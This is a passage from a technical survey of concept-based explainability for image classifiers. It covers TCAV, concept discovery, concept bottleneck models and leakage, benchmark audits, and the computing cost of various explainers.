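| Average of five runs | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| α-TCAV matched to five runs | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| α-TCAV with κ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |

The matched version has roughly a third less variance than the five runs. But collecting more images doesn't reduce any of these spreads, because $\tau_i$ shrinks along with the sensitivity. With $\kappa = 1$, a single image scores above 0.9 one time in ten for a concept the network ignores. Smoothing makes the score steadier, but the tester still needs the comparison with random vectors.

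Schnoor and colleagues advise against splitting the sample, which contradicts Wenkmann and Garreau's advice for TCAV scores. Splitting gives each run a noisier vector, which pulls the average towards 0.5. If an image's true sensitivity is two standard errors above zero, a single run gives a positive vote 98% of the time, but each of five smaller runs does so only 81% of the time. Several runs are still better when the software only counts votes, but one run on the whole sample is enough with the smooth score.

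The experiments used photographs of birds, with ten species and ten labelled attributes, and three versions of a network trained from different random seeds. The researchers drew the example images 250 times for each setting. The matched score had the lowest variance and closely followed the five-run average. Smoothing barely changed which concepts ranked highest.

The same experiments confirm that the choice of negatives matters in a trained network. One reference vector came from comparing all birds that have an attribute with all that lack it. The other came from making this comparison within each species and averaging the results, so that a common species could not dominate. The two vectors could give considerably different shares of positive sensitivities. Schnoor and colleagues state that smoothing can't remove this kind of confounding.

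The same would happen to the laboratories in the worked example. If $\tau$ is 1.6 in both, α-TCAV with $\kappa = 1$ gives laboratory A a score of 0.11 and laboratory B a score above 0.99. A better remedy is to copy the within-species comparison. For the pneumonia detector, the tester would compare films with and without fluid within each hospital and type of scan, then average the vectors.

### Concepts found without labels

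TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thinks of. Discovery methods instead search a network's activations for recurring patterns, which are named afterwards.

ACE (automatic concept-based explanations) starts from images of one class. According to Schmalwasser and colleagues, it cuts the images into patches of similar pixels at several sizes, groups patches that resemble each other, discards unsuitable groups and ranks the rest by their TCAV scores. For the class "lionfish", it finds a group of striped patches.

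CRAFT uses non-negative matrix factorisation. The software stacks the activations from many images or image regions into a table $Z$ and looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries whose product is close to it:

$$Z \approx H^\top U.$$

Each row of $U$ is a direction that serves as a concept, and $H$ contains the amount of each concept in each region. A sparse autoencoder does something similar with a small trained network. Its encoder turns the activations into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero for any given image, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list.

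All three produce patches, directions or units without names. A person usually names each concept by looking at the images that activate it most. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) note in *CE-FAM* that CRAFT's concepts are hard to put into words. Their method trains an extra branch of the classifier to imitate CLIP's description of an image, so that a tester can type a phrase and see where the network responds to it.

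Concept names obtained this way correspond only loosely to regions of the image. Kuroki and Yamasaki compared the regions highlighted in each map with those people had marked for the concept. On ResNet50, an average of 15.4% of a map's weight fell inside the marked region, against 14.6% for an older method, CLIP-Dissect. For parts of objects, the average was 6.7%. Low figures are partly unavoidable when the marked regions are small, but a reader who sees the label "beak" can't assume that the map highlights a beak.

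*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite order. It first generates a list of phrases for each class, then uses a segmentation model to find the matching regions, and keeps concepts that occur often enough and cover enough of the object. It uses regions that show other concepts, rather than random images, as negative examples, so its vectors are not directly comparable with those produced by the original procedure.

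They also propose two measures of a vector's quality: its average cosine with the activations of regions that contain the concept, and its cosine with the class gradient. In the fluid example, laboratory A's vector scores higher on the first measure (0.89 to 0.45) and laboratory B's scores higher on the second (0.95 to −0.32). The second measure shouldn't be used to decide which vector is correct, because it is high for any vector that raises the class score and low for a good vector for a concept that the network ignores.

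A separate problem is that repeating the search may return different concepts, because more than one set of directions can fit the same activations. For example, if three images have activations $(2, 1)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 3)$, non-negative combinations of the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ reproduce all three exactly, and so do non-negative combinations of $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$. One run could therefore return "haze" and "bedside film" as separate concepts, while another returns two mixtures of them. Penalties such as sparsity favour some solutions over others, but the fitting usually starts from random numbers and can still reach different solutions.

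The available comparisons don't show how often this happens. Schmalwasser and colleagues found similar striped patches for the lionfish with FastCAV and the SVM, with TCAV scores of 0.78 and 0.73 respectively. But this comparison tests a change of ranking method, and stripes are an easy case. A laboratory can measure recurrence by repeating the search with different random seeds and images, matching each concept to its closest counterpart in the second run, and reporting how many have a close match. It should do the same on scrambled activations to see how many matches arise by chance.

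### Do the concepts cover what the network does?

A list of concepts can be accurate and still leave out most of what drives the prediction. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, measure this gap. They describe a discovery method as an encoder that turns activations into concept amounts and a decoder that rebuilds the activations. Three errors follow, each a root mean square over a chosen set of images:

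- The reconstruction error (RE) is the distance between the original and rebuilt activations.
- The fidelity error (FE) is the difference in the network's output when its upper part receives the rebuilt activations.
- The model completeness error (MCE) is the smallest possible difference between the network's output and anything that can be computed from the concept amounts.

They prove that

$$\mathrm{MCE} \le \mathrm{FE} \le L_g\,\mathrm{RE},$$

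where $L_g$ is the Lipschitz constant of the upper part $g$. The first inequality holds because rebuilding the activations and running $g$ is one way of computing an output from the concepts, so the best way can't be worse. The second holds because $g$ can magnify an error by at most $L_g$.

Suppose the upper part is $g(z) = -z_1 + 3z_2$, so $L_g = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, and the activations $(2, 1)$ give an output of 1. The reconstructions $(1.7, 0.9)$ and $(2.1, 0.7)$ both have an error of about 0.32, so the bound on the output error is 1.0 in both cases. The first reconstruction still gives an output of 1, because its error lies in a direction along which $g$ is constant. The second gives 0, so its output error equals the bound.

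Kůr and colleagues fitted five discovery methods to a ResNet-50, using 5, 25 and 50 concepts and three random seeds. Most errors were harmless. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its bound just before the final layer and about a tenth one stage earlier. Training a new upper part of the network on the concept amounts reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the fidelity error is a reasonable stand-in for completeness, which nobody can compute exactly.

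The framework also covers how much each concept contributes to the output. If both the decoder and $g$ are linear apart from a constant, a concept's contribution is the same whether one removes the concept, adds it to an empty baseline or multiplies its amount by the gradient. The contributions then add up to the rebuilt output, which differs from the real output by the fidelity error. For a nonlinear decoder, the guarantee was nearly useless in practice because the bounds were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the actual error, or more.

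A complete set of concepts can be meaningless. Rotating the axes of a layer's activations by an arbitrary angle loses no information, so the rotated axes form a complete set, even though no one could name any of them. Kůr and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of concepts needs a separate evaluation.

Completeness is most informative for a list of concepts that people have already defined. The tester can train a simple model to predict the pneumonia network's output from the scores for concepts such as fluid, opacity and an enlarged heart. A large error on new films means that the network probably relies on something outside the list, such as the metal token, or that the simple model is too simple. A small error suggests that the list is complete, but this evidence is weaker because concept scores can carry information that isn't part of the concept's meaning, a problem known as leakage.

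### What a common procedure would have to fix

The examples so far suggest seven items that a shared procedure would need to settle before two laboratories could expect the same answer.

| Item | What to fix and publish | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Concept definition | A written definition with borderline cases, and who applied it | Laboratories label different things with the same word |
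| Example sets | The list of images, from every hospital concerned. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 per concept. | The vector reflects a few unusual images |
| Negatives | Images matched on hospital, scanner and position, plus results for a second set | The sign of the effect can reverse |
| Layer | One layer chosen in advance, or results for several | A tester can pick the layer that gives the preferred answer |
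| Estimator | The difference of means, with its accuracy on new images | Correlated activations can reverse the sign |
| Significance test | The number of runs, the random vectors, the size of the effect and a correction for testing many concepts | Enough runs make a trivial effect significant |
| Completeness | The error in predicting the network's output from the concepts, on new images | The list can miss the evidence the network relies on |

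The negative examples deserve the most attention because more data doesn't reduce errors in them and the significance test doesn't detect them. Testers can also easily forget to correct for testing many concepts. Without it, a tester who tries 50 irrelevant concepts at the usual 5% level should expect two or three to look significant.

Laboratories that agree on all seven items may still reach the same wrong answer. If all the films with fluid come from intensive care and no matched negatives exist, every laboratory will get the same confounded vector. The tester should therefore follow up a concept result with an intervention wherever possible, as with the metal token.

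### Against a single vocabulary

A stricter standard would also fix the list of concepts, so that every model was scored on the same ones. That would make models easy to compare, and shared collections such as Broden already serve this purpose for textures and everyday objects. A fixed list may well be worthwhile within one field, but there are good reasons not to use the same list for all fields.

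The same word can refer to different evidence in different classes. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that "striped" mattered for the class "ladybug" in a network's later layers, although ladybirds have spots. They suspect that the network was responding to blades of grass in the background. A universal list would use the same entry, "striped", for a zebra's coat and for a lawn, and a reader could not tell the two apart from the score alone.

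A general list of concepts would also be too coarse for specialists and too long for everyone else. A radiologist needs to distinguish fluid around the lung from fluid inside it, but someone testing a driving system does not. Requiring everyone to use the same words could hide disagreement, because two hospitals that use "opacity" differently in their reports would appear to be measuring the same thing.

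The more serious problem is that professional vocabularies often omit shortcuts. No radiology textbook lists the metal token or an archive's inverted colours as a sign of pneumonia, so a network that relied on them could score unremarkably on every approved concept. A workable standard could fix how laboratories define and test a concept, and leave each field to maintain its own list with dated versions. Each test should also include a search for unlabelled concepts and the completeness error, because these are the parts that can reveal evidence nobody thought to name.

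## Building concepts into the network

TCAV and the discovery methods look for concepts in a network that learned its task without them. A concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, computes its answer only from scores for named concepts. A hospital must train at least some new layers to turn a finished network into a CBM, but a radiologist can then read the concept scores and change them.

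### Two functions and three ways to train them

The concept predictor $g$ is a deep network that turns an image $x$ into a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. The label predictor $f$, usually a single linear layer, turns those scores into an answer:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

Suppose a pneumonia model has two concepts and computes

$$s = 4\,\hat{c}_{\text{opacity}} + 2\,\hat{c}_{\text{fluid}} - 3,$$

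which the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts into a probability. A film with scores of 0.9 for opacity and 0.3 for fluid gets $s = 1.2$, or 77%. The radiologist can see that opacity contributed 3.6 and fluid 0.6. If she recognises the supposed opacity as a fold of skin, she sets its score to 0. The software reruns only $f$, and the probability drops to 8%. Nguyen and colleagues describe such corrections for chest X-rays, where a doctor changes the value of "effusion" (fluid around the lung) and sees how the diagnosis responds.

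Developers can train the two functions in three ways:

- In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the annotated concepts, and $f$ learns the diagnosis from the annotations themselves.
- In sequential training, $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ produces.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising $\mathcal{L}_{task} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{concept}$, where $\lambda$ sets how much errors in the concepts count.

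The choice of training method affects what happens when a person corrects a concept score. Independent training fits $f$ only to zeros and ones, so a corrected value matches its training data but a score of 0.3 does not. Sequential training fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ produces. If $g$ tends to give films with real fluid a score of 0.6, $f$ learns to treat 0.6 as strong evidence, and correcting the score to 1 moves the diagnosis too far. In joint training, the diagnosis loss also alters $g$, so a concept score can drift towards whatever helps the diagnosis. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes how training $f$ on predicted scores improves the answers but harms the concept predictions and people's ability to correct them.

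Kůr and colleagues note that in some of the original models, $f$ receives the raw concept scores from before the sigmoid. Raw scores have no fixed value for "present", so the developer also has to decide what number to enter when correcting a concept.

### Concepts without hand labels

Newer versions avoid hand labelling by taking their concepts from language models or image-text models such as CLIP. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these versions.

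| Variant | Where the concepts come from |
|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | A model such as CLIP scores how well each phrase on a list fits the image |
| LaBo | A language model writes candidate descriptions, and the software keeps a varied set that separates the classes |
| Post-hoc CBM | The developer adds a concept layer to a network that is already trained |
| VLG-CBM | A vision-language model ties each concept to visible evidence in the image |
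| DN-CBM | The software finds recurring directions in a network and names them afterwards |
| CaBM | A model describes the image in a free-form caption, and a text classifier works from the caption |

In these versions, a phrase's score may not depend on the part of the image it describes, so a score for "red wing" may not be based on the wing. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of label-free CBMs by Jeon and colleagues. When Jeon's team deleted the region that a concept refers to, the concept's score kept 87–90% of its value.

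Some designs also let information bypass the concept scores. A post-hoc CBM can have a residual branch, an extra path from the network's activations to the answer. A concept embedding model (CEM) passes $f$ a vector for each concept, although the user sees only one number. Both designs can improve accuracy, but the displayed scores no longer account for the whole answer.

### How the decimals carry the answer

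Information can leak even through a strict bottleneck. Suppose two bird species both have black wings, but the model gives "black wings" a score of 0.95 for species A and 0.65 for species B. If $f$ computes $s = 10(\hat{c} - 0.8)$ as its evidence for A, the probability of A is 82% for a bird of species A and 18% for a bird of species B. The model distinguishes the species by the exact score, although the user reads "black wings" in both cases.

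If a birdwatcher looks at a bird of species B, confirms that its wings are black and raises the score from 0.65 to 1, the probability of A rises to 88%. Her correction is accurate, but it changes the prediction from B, which was right, to A. Rounding both scores to 1 removes the difference between them, and $f$ can then do no better than chance at telling the two species apart.

Concept scores can carry extra information without anyone intending it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that computing the scores projects the image data onto fewer dimensions, which preserves some of the data's structure. A post on the Alignment Forum, *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, reports that jointly trained bird classifiers put extra information into the concept layer and encode it in very similar ways from run to run. Most of this information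 seems to be in concepts that rarely vary. A concept that is almost always absent gives $f$ little information by itself, so small differences in its score can be used to encode something else.

### Measuring and reducing leakage

One measure, concept-task leakage, compares how much information the predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ and its true value $c_i$ carry about the label $Y$. Before any rescaling, the leakage of one concept is

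$$I(\hat{c}_i; Y) - I(c_i; Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. If the two bird species are equally common, the true value gives no information about which is which, while the predicted score gives one bit. The leakage is therefore one bit. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, makes the same comparison for what two concepts carry about each other.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both to four architectures, each trained once. Concept-task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary CBM, 0.098 for a CEM and 0.108 for a probabilistic CBM, which represents each concept as a distribution. A variant called ECBM scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A model can therefore score near zero without using its concepts to predict the label.

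*Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) proposes a metric called Irrelevant Concept Contribution, which treats a decision as leaking if it draws on concepts irrelevant to the class. The paper uses the metric to compare architectures, training strategies and decision processes, and reports that models can reach state-of-the-art accuracy with only relevant concepts that count in favour of the class. The metric would detect a model that recognises a crow by the score for "red beak". It would probably miss the example above, because black wings are relevant to both species. It also requires someone to decide which concepts are relevant.

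Developers have several ways to reduce leakage besides rounding. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Benign Leakage in Static Concept Embedding Models* replaces the image-dependent vectors in CEMs with a fixed set, which is something like rounding. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, add a training penalty on $I(X;C)$, the information that the concept layer keeps about the image, while preserving $I(C;Y)$, the information it holds about the label. This should remove irrelevant detail, but the difference between 0.95 and 0.65 is information about the label, so the penalty alone creates little pressure to remove it.

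*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that when the concept list is incomplete, some leakage can be necessary for a model to be both accurate and correctable. The example of the two birds supports the claim about accuracy, since no model that uses only "black wings" can separate them. Whether the leakage is acceptable depends on what the user takes the explanation to mean. A birdwatcher may not mind, but a radiologist who reads "opacity" as the complete reason for a diagnosis would be mistaken.

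### Where the accuracy on bird photographs comes from

Most CBM research uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. One annotator per photograph marked 312 attributes such as wing colour. Koh and colleagues reduced these to 112 and replaced the individual annotations with a majority vote for each species. Every photograph of a species therefore has the same concept labels, even one that shows only the bird's head.

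Saralajew and colleagues investigated what information models trained on these labels use. The species-level labels matched the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. A model that reported only what each photograph shows would therefore score about 82% for concept accuracy, but the CBM and CEM they trained scored about 95%. The models could reach that score only by inferring concepts from the species, rather than the species from concepts.

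Classifiers trained to name the species from the annotators' own concept labels for each photograph reached at most 37.5% accuracy, while published CBMs and CEMs report more than 70%. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit, but the large gap still needs explaining.

The team fitted linear classifiers to different parts of each trained model to test whether the displayed scores contain the missing information. The table shows how accurately these classifiers predicted the species.

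| What the classifier receives | CBM, species-level labels | CEM, species-level labels | CBM, per-photograph labels | CEM, per-photograph labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the model's own answer) | 72.6% | 76.9% | 58.2% | 67.5% |
| Concept scores | 69.0% | 69.7% | 57.2% | 52.2% |
| Rounded concept scores | 68.5% | 69.5% | 52.1% | 38.8% |
| Internal concept vectors | – | 75.0% | – | 68.6% |

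The CEM loses 7 to 15 percentage points of accuracy when a classifier is given only the displayed scores, and recovers nearly all of that when the classifier is given the internal vectors. A user who reads the scores is therefore missing part of the basis for the answer. Rounding the scores removes almost no information when the labels are species-level, because each species has a different pattern of zeros and ones that identifies it without any decimals.

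The team then varied the design of the concept predictor by using BagNets. In these networks, each feature depends on a small patch of the image, so the score for "black wings" could not depend on the whole bird. All the models in this table learned from species-level labels, and the last column shows how well a linear classifier identifies the species from the concept scores.

| What each feature can see | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
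|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | Concepts and species jointly | 70.6% | 55.0% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 by 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Joint training made the scores better at identifying species and much worse at identifying concepts, a drift that the joint loss allows. However, most of the extra species information came from the wider view. It is unclear how much of the fall from 72% to 43% reflects closed shortcuts, because a BagNet may be a weaker network and the audit has no ordinary BagNet classifier for comparison. The 43% result also comes from species-level labels, while the 37.5% reference comes from per-photograph labels. With per-photograph labels, the same design reached only 25%.

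Even with small patches, a concept score could still come from the wrong part of the image. In the model with 33-pixel patches, training on species-level labels led the network to predict body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head, which is distinctive for each species. When the team blurred the body part that a concept refers to, the CEM's score for that concept fell by only 0.034 on average, barely more than when they blurred a random area. But blurring the body part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and the concept scores gave almost no indication of why.

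### Using language models to judge explanations

The audit needed detailed annotations, which most datasets lack. CBX-Bench instead has five multimodal language models judge how good an explanation looks. Each judge sees the image, the correct class, the CBM's prediction, and its top five concepts with their weights. It gives a score from 1 to 9 for relevance, faithfulness, diversity and support for the prediction. The benchmark adds up the five scores and rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1:

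$$q = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{5} s_j - 5}{40}.$$

Scores of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 7, for example, give $28/40 = 0.70$.

To check the judges, Karadag and colleagues showed people pairs of explanations from three CBMs for 300 images of birds, objects and scenes. Three people, mostly students, compared the explanations in each of the 900 pairs. All three agreed on only 31.4% of the pairs, so the task is hard for people too. When a majority preferred one explanation, the judges' scores matched that preference 70.7% of the time, against 50% for random rankings. The match rose to 83.3% when the preference was unanimous. With ties included, agreement was 56.9%, against 34.9% by chance. The team used the same human judgments to choose this scoring scheme from several alternatives, so agreement on new images may be somewhat lower.

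The ranking differs sharply from a ranking by accuracy. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, V2C-CBM had the highest accuracy (84.1%) and the lowest explanation score (0.37), while CaBM scored 0.74 with an accuracy of 75.1%. But the human study did not include CaBM, so nobody has checked whether people share the judges' preference for it. CaBM also works from captions, and language models might favour explanations that resemble their own descriptions of an image. The two projects share several authors, which makes an independent check more desirable.

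A bigger problem is that the judges never see inside the model. Their instructions define "faithfulness" as the weights looking plausible, so a CEM that displays "black wings" but decides by its hidden vectors could score very well. A supplier could also tune the wording of its concepts to suit the judges, since their instructions are public and the judge models are free to download. Judges can also be inconsistent. When Karadag and colleagues asked them to choose between two explanations, swapping the order changed the answer in 17% to 33% of cases, which is why the benchmark scores each explanation separately. CBX-Bench is a reasonable way to find explanations that people will like, but an assessor still needs the leakage and occlusion tests.

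### When the vocabulary lacks what the model needs

A missing concept can reduce accuracy and also make the concepts on the list seem to contradict each other. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes the Earth is flat and tracks the distances to the North and South Poles. They expect one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But moving towards the Earth's centre shortens both, which makes no sense without the concept of depth.

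Something similar could happen with chest X-rays. Fluid and an enlarged heart often occur together. When a patient lies down, the heart looks larger on the film, but fluid spreads out and is harder to see. A model with no concept for the patient's position has to handle two findings that usually agree but conflict here.

The formal test uses three models trained on the same activations: a CBM, an ordinary network, and a sparse autoencoder that supplies unnamed directions. Let $Z_{12}$ be the similarity between two known concepts, and let $S_{1j}$ and $S_{2j}$ be their similarities to an unnamed direction $j$. The three are frustrated if

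$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{12}) \ne \operatorname{sign}(S_{1j}\,S_{2j}).$$

In the X-ray example, $Z_{12}$ is positive, but the patient's position has a positive similarity to one concept and a negative similarity to the other. The similarities count only differences that affect the ordinary network's answer in borderline cases. Because of this weighting, if the ordinary network's gradient is the same for every input, the signs always match and the test finds nothing, however much the list omits.

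For a simplified model with normally distributed concepts, Parisini and colleagues derive the best accuracy possible from the known concepts:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{T_1 + 2T_2 + T_3}{T_4 + \sigma^2}}.$$

Here, $T_1$ is the evidence in the known concepts, and $T_2$ is positive if the missing concept reinforces that evidence and negative if it opposes it. $T_3$ is the part of the missing evidence that can be inferred from the known concepts, $T_4$ is the part that can't, and $\sigma^2$ is noise in the labels. With $T_1 = 1$ and $T_4 + \sigma^2 = 1$, accuracy is 75% if the missing concept is unrelated to the known ones ($T_2 = T_3 = 0$). If $T_3 = 0.25$, accuracy is 81% when $T_2 = 0.4$ and 69% when $T_2 = -0.4$. The same concept list can therefore work well or badly depending on how the missing concept relates to it.

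The evidence from real images is weaker. To tell gulls from terns, the team trained one CBM on "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape", and another on those two concepts plus "solid wing pattern". Adding the third concept reduced the frustration between the first two, but the result was barely significant ($p = 0.049$) and came from ten overlapping splits of one dataset. The method is probably most useful for generating suggestions. A developer could look at the images that most strongly activate the frustrating direction and find, say, that they all contain the metal token.

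### What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

As Galliamov and colleagues note, CBMs often lose accuracy, but it is hard to tell how much from recent comparisons because neither the CUB audit nor CBX-Bench includes an ordinary network trained on the same images. The accuracy of CBMs in CBX-Bench also varies widely, from 74.3% to 86.7% on CUB and from 41.9% to 54.6% on Places365, a collection of scenes, so a single figure for the accuracy lost to a bottleneck would mean little.

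Parisini and colleagues compared concept bottleneck models (CBMs) with ordinary networks on 600 simulated datasets. The CBM was less accurate when a missing concept opposed the known ones than when it reinforced them, while the ordinary network did about equally well in both cases. In these simulations, the CBM's loss of accuracy therefore came from the incomplete concept list, not from a harder task.

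A developer can measure how much performance her own system loses with the bottleneck by training the same network with and without it, on the same X-rays and with several random seeds. She should repeat the comparison at a hospital that supplied no training data. A pneumonia network without the bottleneck may owe part of its advantage to recognising which hospital an X-ray came from, as in the experiments by Zech and colleagues, and that part would disappear at a new hospital.

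### Do concept models resist adversarial inputs?

In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) state that concept explanations are more stable than standard ones and that concepts can make models inherently more robust to adversarial attacks. They cite one paper for each claim, and their survey covers work only up to July 2023. This is too little evidence for a safety case. The design itself also gives no general reason to expect protection, because the concept predictor is a deep network and an attacker can follow the gradient through $f$ and $g$ back to the pixels.

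The explanation can change while the answer stays the same. In the pneumonia model, lowering opacity from 0.9 to 0.7 and raising fluid from 0.3 to 0.7 leaves $s$ at 1.2, but the main stated reason shifts substantially towards fluid. If the model leaks, the answer can also change while the explanation stays the same. Moving the "black wings" score from 0.79 to 0.81 changes the predicted species, but the user still reads "black wings".

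One possible advantage of concepts is that software can check them against each other. A film that scores high on both "clear lungs" and "opacity" deserves a second look, and an ordinary network has nothing comparable to check. But an attacker who knows the rule can search for image changes that also satisfy it. A fair test would give the CBM and an ordinary network the same backbone and training, attack both with the same limit on how much each pixel can change, and include attacks on the concept scores as well as the diagnosis.

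### What a successful correction shows

A supplier may demonstrate a CBM by letting a radiologist correct one concept score, which changes a wrong diagnosis to the right one. This shows that $f$ responds to that score in the expected direction, but if $f$ is linear, the assessor could have read that from the sign of the score's weight.

A successful correction doesn't show that the score measures the concept. Suppose a metal token on the film drives the "opacity" score. The radiologist sees clear lungs, sets opacity to 0, and the diagnosis changes to "healthy". The correction works, but the next film with a token will produce the same error, and a busy radiologist may not catch it. Saralajew and colleagues point out that the effect of a correction also becomes unreliable in such a model, because $f$ learned to use the score as evidence of something else. They tested whether the scores respond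 to the right evidence, but did not test corrections.

Results on CUB are particularly easy to overrate. With species-level labels, each species has its own list of 112 values. A tester who corrects all of them to the official values has in effect given the model the species, so high accuracy afterwards is to be expected.

In a more informative test, radiologists enter corrections from the film alone, without knowing the confirmed diagnosis. The assessor counts how many answers improve, get worse or stay the same. The test should include cases where the model was already right about the concept and the radiologist confirms it, for instance by raising 0.65 to 1. If many of those confirmations change the diagnosis, $f$ probably depends on the exact decimal values of the concept scores. The assessor should also edit the films. Removing the token should leave the opacity score unchanged, and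 removing the opacity should lower it.

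## Choosing a method within limits on accuracy and computing time

An explanation can help someone make a decision only if it is ready before they decide. The slowest explainers in the earlier sections take more than a thousand times as long to run as the fastest. For networks with built-in explanations, the drawback may instead be lower accuracy.

### What each explainer costs

Nearly all the computing time goes into passes through the network. A forward pass turns the image into class scores, and a backward pass then computes gradients or relevance. The table assumes, for illustration, that a forward pass takes 10 ms, that a forward and backward pass together take 30 ms, and that the passes run one after another.

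| Explainer | Passes for one map | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 1 forward | 10 ms |
| Gradient, Grad-CAM or LRP | 1 forward and backward | 30 ms |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward and backward | 1.5 s |
| SmoothGrad, 50 samples | 50 forward and backward | 1.5 s |
| Certified gradient map, 100 noisy copies | 100 forward and backward | 3 s |
| Occlusion, 16-pixel patch moved 8 pixels at a time | 730 forward | 7.3 s |
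| LIME or KernelSHAP, 1,000 masked copies | 1,000 forward | 10 s |
| RISE, 4,000 masks | 4,000 forward | 40 s |
| Certified RISE map, 6,000 masks and 100 noisy copies | 600,000 forward | 100 min |

The settings for occlusion and certified RISE come from Anani and colleagues. A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 ms to process each frame, so only the first two rows fit. A gradient map takes 30 ms, including the prediction, which leaves 3 ms for everything else the computer has to do with the frame.

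Measured times follow this order only roughly. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) gives times for 13 explainers on eight networks, one of them a CNN. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) and *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) give times for ResNets. All times are in seconds per image.

| Explainer | Nishankar and colleagues, mean of eight networks | *Hidden Monotonicity*, ResNet18 | *O-Shap*, ResNet18 to ResNet101 |
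|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.032 | 0.006 | – |
| SmoothGrad | 0.021 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.027 | 0.022 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.007 | – |
| RISE | 0.67 | – | 2.8 to 10.3 |
| Occlusion | 11.0 | 238 | 36 to 123 |

Occlusion times differ mostly because the settings differ, so a time means little without the patch size and step. A 16-pixel patch that moves 8 pixels at a time has 729 positions on a 224 by 224 image. If it moves one pixel at a time, it has 43,681, which would take more than seven minutes in the budget. Occlusion took 2.0 seconds on satellite and aerial images in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) and 115 seconds on eye images in *SSplain* (2025).

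Some of the other figures are hard to believe. SmoothGrad computes at least one gradient map, so it can't be faster than the gradient. Integrated gradients normally needs dozens of gradients, but on ResNet18 it took only a millisecond longer than a single gradient. The timer may have stopped too early, because a program can continue before the graphics processor (GPU) has finished the work sent to it. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) avoids this by waiting for the GPU to finish before reading the clock, and runs one warm-up image first.

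### What batching changes

A GPU can process many images at once, so 50 passes rarely take 50 times as long as one. If a batch of 50 forward passes takes 50 ms instead of 500 ms, RISE needs 80 batches and takes 4 seconds instead of 40. This is still over a hundred times too slow for the camera.

Batching requires all the inputs in advance. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that integrated gradients can batch its steps because they lie on a fixed line. A variant called guided integrated gradients chooses each step from the result of the previous one, so it has to run them in sequence.

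Batches also take memory, and a computer in a car or a scanner may not have as much as occlusion needs. Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Occlusion*, measured 36.3 GB of GPU memory for occlusion and 1.6 GB for HiResCAM on the same prostate-cancer network.

A supplier's figure for images per second is no substitute for the delay on a single image. Processing images in batches can shorten the average time per image while delaying individual images. This delay doesn't matter to a hospital explaining a model's results on last year's X-rays, so it can fill each batch with images from different patients. With a live camera, waiting to collect 50 frames would delay the first by more than a second and a half.

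### Training a network to predict explanations

An amortised explainer is a second network that learns to produce the explanation in a single pass. The cost moves into training, which the developer pays for once. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, did this for Shapley values. At each training step, the software draws an image $x$, a class $y$ and a random set $S$ of features, and measures the score $v(S)$ with only those features present. It then adjusts the explainer's weights $\theta$ to reduce

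$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x, y; \theta)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The predicted shares of the visible features have to add up to the rise in score that those features cause. Nobody needs to compute true Shapley values first. A last step restores completeness by dividing any gap equally among the features. For example, if the explainer gives three regions 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1 but the score rose by 0.85, the shares add up to 0.7, which is 0.15 short, so each region gets another 0.05.

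On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to match FastSHAP's accuracy. At about 10 ms per evaluation, that takes 12 to 20 seconds, while FastSHAP takes about 10 ms for one pass through an explainer similar in size to the model. However, the largest of these datasets had 96 features, which makes it an easier problem than an X-ray.

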